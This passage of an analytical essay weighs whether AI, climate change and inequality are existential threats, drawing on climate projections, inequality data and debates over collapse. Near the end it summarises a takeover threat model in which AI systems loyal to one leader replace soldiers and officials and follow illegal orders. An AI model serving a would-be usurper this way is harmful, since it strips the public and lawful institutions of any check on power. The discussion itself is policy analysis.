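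Simon Goldstein, a researcher at the Australian Catholic University who signed the sentence, replied that AI differed from the other threats mainly in being "completely unregulated". He asked whether anyone would let private companies develop nuclear weapons or "super viruses" for profit without government oversight. Goldstein was arguing that AI is neglected, which doesn't address Miller's point about probability. His description of AI as unregulated is also out of date, since the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but Garcia reports that no universal rules yet cover military uses of AI.

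The Canadian writer Stephen Downes objected that the sentence omits climate change, and that reducing the risk of extinction from any cause should be a global priority. If he is right about the second point, almost anyone could agree with the sentence as worded, and the assumption worth debating is that AI is likely enough to cause extinction to deserve the effort. The signatories gave no figure for that likelihood.

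### The effects of leaving threats out

Guterres left out pandemics and nuclear war, the two dangers to which the 2023 sentence compares AI. Nuclear war is the more surprising omission. According to Kemp, recent estimates suggest that a full-scale nuclear war could cause more than five billion casualties. Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thinks the danger is growing. He writes in the Global Challenges Foundation's report that officials in the nine nuclear-armed states increasingly make nuclear threats. Some of these states have also widened the circumstances in which they would consider using the weapons.

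War came first among Guterres's four tests of power, but a reader who knew only the three-threat statement might conclude that the nuclear danger had receded. Like Hendrycks, Guterres also cited past international cooperation as a model for AI.

His choice also obscures two ways AI could kill large numbers of people. The risk Garcia considers gravest, AI in nuclear command, is also a nuclear threat, and a pathogen that a terrorist designed with AI would be a pandemic threat. An official guided only by the three threats could overlook both, unless they read "runaway AI" very broadly. The foundation's own list has a similar gap. It has no chapter on pandemics, even though Romana Kofler of the UN's space office, writing there about asteroids, uses COVID-19 as her example of a rare event with lasting global consequences.

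The three threats Guterres chose are all processes that he believes are under way and getting worse, whereas nuclear wars and pandemics are events that may or may not happen. Listing processes encourages governments to change course, while listing events encourages them to guard against an accident or an attack. The 2023 sentence grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which made AI look like something that might strike one day. That description fits a sudden loss of control better than it fits a future in which AI gradually concentrates wealth and power in a few hands, the outcome Lazar and colleagues thought more likely.

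Omitting climate change and inequality also made the sentence easier for companies to support. An executive could sign it without taking a position on how much electricity data centres use or who profits from AI. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute responded by telling Popular Science that AI was already "fueling climate collapse with resource consumption". The organisers may not have intended to make signing easier for companies, and a longer text would probably have attracted fewer names. But because of the omission, one can infer little from a signature about what else the signatory considered a priority.

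### Whether the threats on a list are equally serious

Putting dangers on one list could imply that they are equally severe or equally likely, or only that they all need action. Writers differ on which they mean, and most leave it unclear.

The Forum ranks its 33 risks by severity. Its respondents consider societal polarisation "the third-most severe risk over the next two years". The declaration from Toronto placed climate change just behind nuclear war. In a passage that Common Dreams quoted in 2021, the Bulletin wrote that "nuclear war and climate change pose severe threats to humanity, yet go largely unaddressed", without comparing the severity of the two.

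The foundation also uses a threshold, defining a global catastrophic risk as one that can "threaten the lives of a large part of humanity, across multiple continents" (Global Challenges Foundation). A very unlikely risk can meet that definition, and the foundation's staff point this out in their conclusion by comparing asteroids with a collapse of the AMOC, the system of Atlantic currents that carries heat northwards. They write that the world mobilises when the chance of an asteroid impact passes 1%. They consider an AMOC collapse "far higher" in probability and just as catastrophic, yet no comparable arrangements exist for it.

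The 1% threshold first came into use in January 2025, when astronomers calculated a 1.3% chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in December 2032 and the UN's space office notified every member state. The estimate peaked at 3.1% and had fallen to 0.004% by late February. The asteroid is about 60 metres wide and could have caused severe damage up to 80 kilometres from the point of impact, enough to destroy a city but well short of the foundation's definition. Asteroids wider than a kilometre could threaten civilisation, but astronomers believe they have found more than 96% of those. The contrast is therefore even stronger than the foundation's staff suggest, because the world has a working warning system for a danger to one region but none for a danger they consider global and more probable.

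Guterres's recorded words support, at most, the claim that all three threats need action. Comparing AI with other international problems on 16 September, he said that "global cooperation is indispensable", according to Global Issues, and he gave no ranking or probability for any of the three. The 2023 sentence, read literally, is also only a call for priority. But dangers that all need action do not necessarily need equal action, because the effort each deserves depends partly on what that effort would achieve. Asteroids are on the foundation's list partly because people can do something about them. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about 33 minutes. Nobody has yet carried out a comparable demonstration for an AI system that has escaped human control.

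## Climate change: how far it is existential

Scientists have measured climate change more thoroughly than any other danger on these lists. The argument that it is existential has several steps. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, and the warming damages ice sheets, ocean currents and forests. Harvests fall and some places become too hot to live in. Hungry or displaced people then fight, and governments fail. Instruments record the first steps, but nobody has observed governments failing in this way on a global scale.

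### Warming so far, and under current policies

From January to September 2026, the global average temperature was about 1.47°C above the pre-industrial level, according to World Meteorological Organization (WMO) figures in WAM's *WMO State of Climate 2026 gives new meaning* (2026). El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, will probably push the figure for the whole year higher. The Paris limit of 1.5°C refers to long-term warming, which is closer to 1.4°C. Sea level rose by 3.9 millimetres a year over the past decade, up from 2.4 between 1993 and 2002, according to Financial Express' *A hotter planet, a stronger El Nino* (2026).

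Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that in October the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) called a breach of the 1.5°C limit "imminent and unavoidable". In UNEP's most favourable scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and then falls. This would require governments to cut emissions by 45% by 2035, while their present pledges would achieve 11–15%. They would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, roughly eight years of current emissions. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that UNEP doubts whether removal on that scale is possible.

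UNEP estimates that current policies could lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, with further warming after that. Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, expects 2.7°C, up from 2.6°C last year, according to LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action*. NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* puts the project's 2015 estimate at about 3.6°C. The projection has fallen by almost a degree since the Paris Agreement, with nearly all of that drop before 2021.

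Warming could exceed either estimate, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Scientists express this response as climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) gave a central estimate of 2.6°C of warming under today's policies, with a range of about 2.1 to 3.3°C, so those policies could well take the world past 3°C.

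A recent measurement may point towards the upper end of the range. The Earth's energy imbalance is the difference between energy arriving from the Sun and heat escaping to space. From 2001 to 2025 it grew by 0.3 watts per square metre per decade, compared with 0.13 over the whole period since 1960, according to National Herald's *Earth accumulating heat at accelerating rate* (2026). Scientists disagree about the reason. Cleaner ship fuel has removed pollution that used to reflect sunlight, which would be a one-off effect. If the warming itself is thinning low clouds, the climate is probably more sensitive than the best estimate. *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (James Hansen and colleagues, 2025) argues for a sensitivity of 4.5°C, which is higher than most scientists in the field accept.

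### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, even if warming stops. In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence for tipping points in 16 parts of the system. They put the most likely thresholds at about 1.5°C of warming for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, 3.5°C for the Amazon rainforest, and 4°C for the system of Atlantic currents called the AMOC. These estimates are very uncertain, with a range of 1.4 to 8°C for the AMOC.

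Some systems look more fragile now than they once did. By late 2025, scientists thought the Earth was already too warm for most tropical coral reefs to survive and that the Amazon could suffer lasting changes below 2°C of warming, according to Qazinform's *World ‘very likely’ to exceed 1.5C climate goal in next decade*.

The evidence on the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is mixed. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, subjected 34 climate models to extreme conditions, and the circulation weakened in all of them but never stopped entirely. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) examined simulations that continue beyond 2100 and found that the northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of those with high emissions and 25% of those with low emissions. These percentages are shares of model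 runs, not probabilities for the real ocean, but they are a good reason to extend the analysis beyond 2100.

Two facts limit how much tipping points add to the case for extinction. Ice sheets melt over centuries or millennia, so people would have time to retreat from the coast, though at enormous cost. Crossing a tipping point also doesn't necessarily cause runaway warming. The scientist Ben Poulter explains in Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31* (2026) that wetlands, wildfires and thawing permafrost release more greenhouse gases as the planet heats up. However, most estimates of the extra warming this century are in tenths of a degree.

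Tapio Schneider and colleagues simulated a much larger jump in *Possible climate transitions from breakup of stratocumulus decks under greenhouse warming* (2019). In their simulation, the low clouds that shade subtropical oceans broke up once carbon dioxide passed about 1,200 parts per million, which added about 8°C of warming. The concentration in 2025 was 426.8 parts per million, and current policies would not bring it close to 1,200 this century.

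### Food, heat and conflict

Andrew Hultgren and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, used harvest records from more than 12,000 regions to estimate how six staple crops respond to heat. After allowing for farmers' adaptation, they found that each further degree of warming lowers world food production by about 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended intake. Going from today's 1.4°C of warming to 2.7°C would therefore lower it by about 155 calories per person per day. This is a serious loss, but the world would still produce a great deal of food, and who went hungry would depend heavily on who could afford to buy it.

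An average also hides bad years. Four countries export most of the world's maize, and there is now almost no chance that all four will lose more than a tenth of their crop in the same year. Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues (2018) calculated that the annual chance would rise to 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. They assumed that farmers would keep growing the same varieties in the same places, which is unlikely.

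The human body can also survive only so much humid heat, which researchers measure with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. This reading shows how far sweating can cool a person. In *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber (2010) argued that nobody could survive a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C for more than a few hours. They calculated that some regions would start to reach this limit regularly at about 7°C of global warming, and most places where people now live at 11–12°C. Laboratory tests on young, healthy adults have since found that the body begins to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C in humid air, so dangerous conditions will arrive with much less warming. But people could still use air conditioning or live in cooler regions.

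The next step in the argument is that hunger and heat lead to war. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, asked 11 experts how much the climate had influenced armed conflict within countries over the past century. The experts' best estimates ranged from 3% to 20% of the risk. They thought 4°C of warming would bring a 26% chance of a substantial increase in conflict. They also ranked poverty, weak government and inequality between groups as more important causes than climate.

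Here the evidence changes from measurement to conjecture. Projections of temperature and harvests are uncertain, but researchers derive them from physics and long records and can check them over time. The 26% figure is a summary of what informed people believe. Researchers have neither a past case to study nor a tested model for the final step, from more civil wars to the collapse of states worldwide.

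### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

Luke Kemp and ten colleagues thought that scientists should be studying this last step. In *Climate Endgame* (PNAS, 2022), they asked whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or eventually human extinction, and called the subject "dangerously underexplored". They did not claim that either outcome was likely, but argued that sensible risk management includes examining the worst cases as well as the expected one.

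They gave four reasons for concern. Changes in climate have contributed to the fall of past societies and to mass extinctions. Warming could set off other disasters, such as wars between states or epidemics. Many smaller stresses, including lost farmland, debt and water shortages, could combine until whole systems fail together. Climate change could also prevent humanity from recovering from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. Three of these reasons treat climate change at least partly as a risk factor. The one about recovery matters most for the loss of humanity's potential.

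Their research agenda had four questions:

- How far could climate change drive mass extinctions of species?
- By what mechanisms could it kill or sicken very large numbers of people?
- How vulnerable are societies to cascades in which conflict, political instability and financial crisis feed one another?
- How can researchers combine all this with other global dangers in an "integrated catastrophe assessment"?

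They also wanted the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal with *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022). They objected that researchers had not neglected extreme futures, because thousands of studies already used scenarios with implausibly high emissions. They thought Kemp's group relied on such scenarios too. *Climate Endgame* says that by 2070 about two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million today, but this figure assumes both high emissions and rapid population growth. Burgess and colleagues also worried that dwelling on catastrophe could do harm, including by causing despair.

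Kemp and colleagues answered that the risks were "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". In response to another letter, by Avit Bhowmik and colleagues, they denied that studying extreme risks was in tension with democratic climate action.

The critics have the stronger argument on emissions, since the estimate of 2.7°C is well below the warming in the highest scenarios. Both sides can be right about neglect, because researchers can use an extreme emissions scenario to project rainfall or crop yields without examining what happens to governments. The critics' objection also does not refute the central point of *Climate Endgame*. Moderate emissions could bring 3°C or more if the climate turned out to be unusually sensitive, and a society might fail with less warming than that.

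Few climate scientists predict human extinction, and the IPCC does not project it in any of its scenarios. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance that climate change would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000. He told the New York Times journalist Chico Harlan in September 2026 that AI was the bigger danger to humanity's survival. Bill Gates argued in 2025 that people would still be able to live and thrive in most places on Earth.

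Katherine Richardson of the University of Copenhagen is less sure. She told Harlan that nearly all human progress took place within a narrow temperature range, and that nobody knows whether people could thrive in a world two or three degrees warmer. This is a strong objection to Gates's confidence, but it is a much weaker claim than a prediction of human extinction.

### Island states and the International Court of Justice

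Leah Stokes, an environmental policy professor in California, argues that climate change is already killing people, so the existential threat it poses, unlike the one from AI, is not hypothetical. But deaths from heat and floods don't show that humanity's survival is in danger. The strongest evidence that climate change threatens the existence of particular communities comes from low-lying islands.

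Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports UNEP's finding that a further five to ten centimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 would double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific and turn fresh water salty. UNEP writes that for countries in these regions, "the collapse of habitability has already begun".

Paul Kench and colleagues (2018) compared aerial photographs and satellite images of Tuvalu's 101 islands and found that their total land area had grown by 2.9% over four decades, because waves had piled up sand and gravel. This refutes the idea that the islands are steadily disappearing under the water, but it doesn't show that people will be able to stay. An island can be uninhabitable without losing any land if it has no drinkable groundwater and floods every few months.

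Vanuatu led the campaign to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. In its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the court unanimously held that states have duties under international law to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions. The opinion is not binding but carries legal weight. After summarising the IPCC's findings, the judges wrote that these findings underscored the "urgent and existential threat posed by climate change". Near the end, they called climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions that imperils all forms of life".

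The judges did not estimate the risk of extinction, though the second phrase sounds like a claim about it. They were deciding what states owe one another, and they accepted the IPCC's account of the science, which describes severe and widespread harm.

The judges also found that a state which loses one of its constituent elements, such as its territory, does not necessarily lose its statehood. Australia had already promised in a treaty to keep recognising Tuvalu, and it offers residence to up to 280 Tuvaluans a year. An island state might therefore keep its UN seat and fishing rights while its citizens lived abroad, but the community on the islands and its way of life would probably not survive.

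### What AI adds to the warming

AI contributes to climate change mainly through data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run it. Their electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The IEA expects it to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) by 2030, which implies a current total of about 500 TWh. It attributes about 75% of the increase to facilities built for AI. The IEA has also given a slightly lower projection of 945 TWh, which it says would be just under 3% of the world's electricity in 2030.

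TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that AI data centres alone will need an extra 350 TWh a year, more than Great Britain uses. That increase would be over a third of all data-centre electricity use in 2030, not counting what AI already consumes.

Data centres' emissions depend on where their electricity comes from. The IEA expects that by 2030 coal will supply about half the power for China's AI data centres and gas about 60% of the power for American data centres, while renewables will supply about 70% for those in the European Union. In 2025 the IEA put the sector's emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It projects that they will rise by 70%, which would bring them to a little over 300 million tonnes, roughly 0.5% of the 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases that humanity emitted in 2025.

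The effect on temperature is also small. UNEP estimates that 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide add about 0.1°C, so a decade of data-centre emissions at the 2030 level would add less than 0.002°C. But the total could keep growing well after 2030. Developers in the United States plan about 180 gigawatts of new gas-fired power stations linked to data centres, nearly as much as the European Union's entire gas capacity, and a gas plant can run for decades. The IEA does not expect all the planned data centres to go ahead, because grids and chip factories cannot keep up.

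Supporters of the industry reply that AI will save more carbon than it emits. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that wide use of existing AI applications, such as software that runs buildings and power grids more efficiently, could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. That is more than four times the projected emissions of data centres in 2030. In *Green and intelligent* (2025), Nicholas Stern and colleagues put the possible savings from the electricity, food and road transport sectors at 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035.

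These figures describe what could happen if companies and governments adopted the tools widely. The IEA itself saw no momentum that would ensure such adoption and warned that the overall effect might be marginal. Many of the applications are modest forecasting or control programs that don't need the huge models behind most of the new demand. The savings could still materialize, but AI's electricity use is so far much better documented.

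### Which senses climate change meets

Climate change is an existential threat to some low-lying island communities. Measured sea levels and projections of flooding only a few decades ahead are good evidence for this. The threat to their legal statehood is weaker, given the court's decision.

Nobody has shown that climate change is an existential threat in the sense of human extinction. At the warming that current policies imply, no known mechanism would kill everyone, and the remaining probability of extinction comes from possibilities that scientists can't rule out. The case for a permanent loss of humanity's potential is somewhat stronger, because a collapse could cause that loss without killing everyone. But it depends on the conjecture that warming would lead to such a collapse, and on the further claim that the survivors would never rebuild. The claim that warming is a risk factor for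 humanity as a whole is better supported, since experts can at least estimate roughly how much it raises the chance of war.

The claim that climate change is an existential threat, and so deserves emergency priority, has been accepted more in words than in policy. Britain's House of Commons declared a climate emergency in 2019, and the International Court of Justice has now called the threat existential. But governments have mostly continued to treat climate change as an ordinary policy problem, and global emissions in 2025 were about level with the record set in 2024.

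## Inequality: a threat in itself or a cause of others

If inequality threatens humanity, it does so through what it leads people and governments to do, since no level of inequality could kill everyone in the way an engineered virus might. Unequal societies might collapse, inequality might make other disasters more likely or harder to survive, and AI might let a small group keep its advantage for ever. Guterres also said that inequalities were deepening, which is true of some and false of others.

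### Which inequalities are deepening

Income is what a person receives in a year, and wealth is what a person owns, minus debts. In *World Inequality Report 2026*, Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues (2025) estimate both for every country. In 2025 the richest tenth of the world's adults received 53% of all income and owned 75% of all wealth. The poorest half received 8% of income and owned 2% of wealth.

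The table compares recent figures with older ones. The income and wealth shares are from Gómez-Carrera and colleagues. The spending figures are from *The present and future of global inequality* by Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman (2026), who prefer spending to income because surveys in poor countries record it more reliably. The gaps between countries are from Paul and Sumner, who weight each country by its population and use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (one party has everything).

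| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income share of the world's richest tenth | 58% (2000) | 53% (2025) | Falling |
| Average spending of the richest tenth, as a multiple of the poorest half's | About 40 (2000) | 18 (2025) | Falling |
| Wealth share of the richest 0.001% | 3.8% (1995) | 6.1% (2025) | Rising |
| Wealth share of the poorest half | About 2% (early 2000s) | About 2% (2025) | Flat |
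| Gap between countries' averages (Gini) | 0.68 (1990) | 0.44 (2015) | Fell, then flat |
| The same gap without China and India | 0.55 (1990) | Over 0.62 (2024) | Rising |

Income inequality among the world's people has fallen since 2000, which Our World in Data's *Economic Inequality* attributes to rapid growth in parts of Asia. Gómez-Carrera and colleagues conclude that it is increasing, but their evidence supports this mainly for the very top. Since 1980, incomes have grown by more than 1.8% a year for the richest 0.1% and for each smaller, richer group within it, compared with 1.2% for the richest tenth and 1.8% for the poorest half. Growth was slowest in the middle.

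Wealth follows a similar pattern. The richest 0.001%, about 56,000 adults, now own three times as much as the poorest half of humanity. Billionaires' wealth has grown by about 8% a year after inflation since 1995, a rate that multiplies a fortune tenfold in 30 years. But the richest 1% received 36.7% of all the growth in wealth over that period and own 37% of the total today, so their share can hardly have changed, and most of the increase in concentration has been among a much smaller group.

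The gap between countries narrowed mainly because China and India grew quickly. It widened among other countries. The average person in North America and Oceania still earns about 13 times as much as the average person in sub-Saharan Africa. Paul and Sumner think the narrowing stopped around 2015. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues find that global inequality in spending has kept falling slowly, but they worry that trade disputes could end the decline.

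Evidence on inequality within countries is mixed. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues find that the within-country part of global inequality has stayed about the same since 2000. The richest tenth's share of spending fell from about 40% to 35% in India but rose from 31% to 33% in the United States. IIASA's *Subnational income inequality* reports that a study of 151 countries over three decades found income inequality worsening for half the world's people. The two findings are compatible because average inequality can stay the same while inequality worsens for half the people. Household surveys tend to miss the richest people, and Paul and Sumner did not adjust for this.

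Researchers also disagree about whether inequality between countries or within them matters more. Sundaram (2025), in *Continued Inaction Despite G20 Report on Worsening Inequality*, says that differences between countries still account for by far the larger share of global income inequality and complains that the debate neglects them. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues expect differences within countries to account for more than half of inequality in spending by the mid-2030s.

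### Whether inequality destroys societies

Luke Kemp, lead author of *Climate Endgame*, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that inequality makes societies prone to collapse. A "Goliath" is his name for a society in which a few people dominate the rest by force. In his account, elites compete for status, take more and more from everyone else and capture the state. The state then loses revenue and its people's loyalty, and a drought or invasion it might once have survived brings it down. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) describes the book as a synthesis of the history of more than 300 states.

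The argument holds only if inequality was a cause of collapse, not just common in states that collapsed. Nearly all the large states of the ancient world were very unequal, including those that lasted for centuries, so a list of unequal states that fell proves little. Comparing how long more and less equal states survived would help, but the records are poor. According to Peace Magazine, Kemp himself acknowledges that 99.99% of the people who lived in those millennia are missing from them. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. Growing inequality could explain that pattern, but so could exhausted soil or accumulating enemies.

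Modern history makes it difficult to defend any simple version of the claim that inequality is an existential threat in itself. According to Gómez-Carrera and colleagues, the richest tenth have received at least half of the world's income since 1820. Over about the same period, the world's population grew eightfold and average income sixteenfold. Revolutions brought down some very unequal states, such as tsarist Russia, but civilisation as a whole kept growing.

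Even if inequality did destroy states, their subjects might not have regretted it. *The People's History of Collapse*, a forum post on the book, praises Kemp for challenging histories written from the elite's point of view and asking whether collapse is always a disaster. Kemp argues that ordinary people were often healthier once their rulers had gone, which would make many past collapses the opposite of an existential catastrophe.

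To argue from these cases that humanity is in danger, Kemp must also assume that the next collapse will be different. In its description of the book, Penguin (2025) says that a future collapse will probably be "global, swift and irreversible" because modern systems are so closely connected. This is partly plausible, since few people now know how to grow their own food and a failing state today may have nuclear weapons. But no database of past states can test whether a future collapse would be irreversible, because people survived every collapse in it and built new states. Inequality would also be a cause of the catastrophe rather than the catastrophe itself, because the weapons would cause the deaths.

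Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay tried to show the mechanism mathematically in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)* (2014). Their model has two classes: commoners, who work, and elites, who only consume. Two of its four equations describe nature (*y*) and the store of food and goods (*w*):

*dy/dt* = γ*y*(λ − *y*) − δ*x*<sub>C</sub>*y*

*dw/dt* = δ*x*<sub>C</sub>*y* − *C*<sub>C</sub> − *C*<sub>E</sub>

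Nature regrows at a rate that depends on γ and on its maximum size, λ. Each of the *x*<sub>C</sub> commoners extracts an amount given by δ. What they extract goes into the store, and the consumption of the two classes, *C*<sub>C</sub> and *C*<sub>E</sub>, comes out of it. Each member of the elite consumes κ times as much as a commoner, so κ measures inequality. The other two equations describe how births and deaths change the size of each class.

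When κ is 100, each elite consumes as much as a hundred commoners, so one elite for every hundred commoners is enough to double total consumption. As the store runs down, everyone's ration shrinks by the same proportion. Commoners soon begin to starve, and their death rate can rise from 1% to 7% a year. The elites don't starve until their rations fall below a commoner's normal ration, so their numbers keep growing while the workforce dies out. Eventually nobody is left to produce anything, and the society doesn't recover even though nature does.

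Societies in the model can also collapse without any inequality, if people use up nature too quickly. A moderately unequal society, with κ at 10, can last at some birth rates. So even on the model's own assumptions, inequality is not necessary for collapse and does not always cause it.

Those assumptions drew strong criticism. Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist known for his work on collapse, replied that there is no evidence that elite consumption brought down ancient societies. The model has no government, trade or invention, and its people never change class or rebel, even when they are starving. News reports called the paper a NASA study, but NASA said it had neither requested nor reviewed it.

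The model's mechanism also depends on the rich consuming too much, which is different from owning a lot. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues find that the richest 1%'s share of the world's spending has fallen steadily since 2000 and is now below that of the poorest half. HANDY shows that inequality could destroy a society under certain conditions, but it isn't evidence that our society meets them.

### Inequality as a risk factor

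In November 2025 a committee of economists and other experts, led by the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, delivered the first report on global inequality for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. *G20 Extraordinary Committee of Independent Experts on Global Inequality* (Stiglitz, Abdenur and colleagues, 2025), which South Africa had commissioned, warned of an "inequality emergency", according to Wits University's *G20 Report* (2025), and called for an international panel to study the problem. The term "emergency" implies that action is urgent, but not that humanity might not survive.

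The committee's case was largely about the harm inequality does elsewhere. The Brussels Times' *G20 experts call for panel to address global inequality* summarises it as undermining democracy, the economy and efforts against climate change. The committee calculated that the richest 1% captured 41% of the new wealth created between 2000 and 2024, while the poorest half received 1%. The *G20 Global Inequality Report*, a summary from the Massachusetts research institute PERI, says instead that the poorest half "increased their wealth by just 1%", a different and much bleaker claim. That claim is hard to reconcile with Gómez-Carrera and colleagues' finding that this group's wealth has grown by about 3.4% a year since 1995.

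PERI also reports the committee's finding that very unequal countries are seven times more likely than more equal ones to experience democratic decline. The G20's *Technical Note* (2025) counts 174 of 209 countries and territories as highly unequal by the committee's definition, a Gini above 0.4 for income after tax. The other 35 probably differ in other ways too, such as being richer or having older democracies, which weakens the comparison. In a more careful comparison, *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (2025), Eli Rau and Susan Stokes found inequality to be one of the strongest predictors of democratic erosion, even in rich and long-established democracies.

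It is less certain whether inequality makes people worse at facing a common danger. Frank Elgar and colleagues (2020) compared 84 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic and found more deaths where incomes were more unequal. James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) found that income inequality did not help to predict which countries had civil wars, but Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues (2011) found that inequality between ethnic groups did. The experts whom Mach consulted about climate and conflict also named inequality between groups as a driver of conflict. Inequality between groups therefore seems to predict war better than inequality between individuals.

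Good evidence shows that disasters hurt poor people most. Jayati Ghosh and Stiglitz write in their foreword to the *World Inequality Report* that the poorest half of humanity bear about 75% of the income losses from climate change, relative to their incomes. The richest tenth account for 47% of the emissions from consumption. But a family in a flood zone is in danger because it is poor, and would be in the same danger if everyone else were poor too. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues write that in most countries where extreme poverty persists, the problem is too little growth rather than worsening inequality.

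Supporters of redistribution can answer that inequality matters because the money needed to protect people exists but belongs to others. Gómez-Carrera and colleagues calculate that a 3% annual tax on fewer than 100,000 very rich people would raise over $750 billion, about as much as low- and middle-income countries spend on education. Governments with little wealth also have less to spend when disaster comes, and the same researchers find that public wealth has stayed below 100% of the world's yearly income since 1995, while private wealth has grown from about 350% to over 500%.

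There is a good case that inequality is a risk factor for disasters in general, but a weaker one that it is a risk factor for existential catastrophe, because nobody has estimated how much less likely such a catastrophe would be in a more equal world.

### Rafizadeh's defence of the grouping

Majid Rafizadeh's column moves from one of these claims to the other. He first sets a permanent halt to humanity's progress as the test of an existential threat, then says that inequality "erodes social cohesion, concentrates power and amplifies the other two threats". In support, he cites the shares of income and wealth in the *World Inequality Report*, notes that climate change hits the poor hardest, and raises the concern that AI could concentrate power and displace workers in poorer economies. He expects grievances, instability and conflict to follow.

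The shares are correct, but they measure the present level of inequality, not whether progress could stop. The point about climate shows that inequality determines who suffers, but not that it makes the climate crisis more likely to end civilisation, as a multiplier would have to do to meet his definition. In the passage about AI, AI causes inequality, not the other way round. His chain of consequences ends with institutions losing their legitimacy, which is serious, but many countries have recovered from it.

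He does use the word "permanent" in this part of the column, where he warns of large populations facing "permanent exclusion from opportunity and security". That is a permanent loss for those people, but humanity's progress could continue without them, as it has for much of history.

The evidence that inequality is a multiplier doesn't meet Rafizadeh's own test. He could repair the argument by counting anything that makes a permanent halt more likely as an existential threat, but then poor education and corruption might qualify too. He also assumes that governments can still reverse inequality, since he recommends progressive taxes and universal social protection. The World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary* takes the same view and calls inequality "a political choice". History supports this view, as the richest 1%'s share of the world's income fell from 26% in 1910 to 16% in 1970. Inequality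 could be an existential threat in itself only if something made it irreversible.

### Whether AI could make inequality permanent

Some researchers think AI could make extreme inequality permanent. Rich and powerful people have always depended on others to work for them, fight for them and carry out their orders, and those people could strike, desert or refuse. If AI did all of this work, these researchers argue, a small group could take everything and never have to give it back. This would be lock-in, a bad order that people can't in practice reverse.

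The first premise is that AI will weaken workers. Labour's share of the world's income fell from 61% in 1980 to 53% in 2025, according to Gómez-Carrera and colleagues, but the fall began decades before today's AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. Employment among older workers in the same jobs did not fall. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no measurable effect of AI on earnings or hours.

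AI can also narrow gaps between workers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that when more than 5,000 customer-support agents received an AI assistant, the least experienced improved most and the best hardly improved. These studies concern systems that helped people or took over some of their tasks, so they can't show what would happen to wages if AI could do nearly every job.

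The second premise is that few people will control the AI. Rafizadeh notes that the United States has the large majority of the most advanced computing power, with China a distant second, which leaves most countries dependent on foreign systems. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025) put the American share at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. They also found that companies' share had doubled since 2019, to 80%. Their data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so the exact figures are uncertain. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues say that about half a million people with more than $30 million each dominate the ownership of AI businesses.

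However, those businesses compete with one another, and several publish models that anyone can download. Access to AI is therefore more widespread than ownership of computers, although a person with one copy of a model cannot compete with a company running millions.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the next step in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry about a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company, and they describe how such a person might seize power:

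- The leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person and will not refuse an illegal order.
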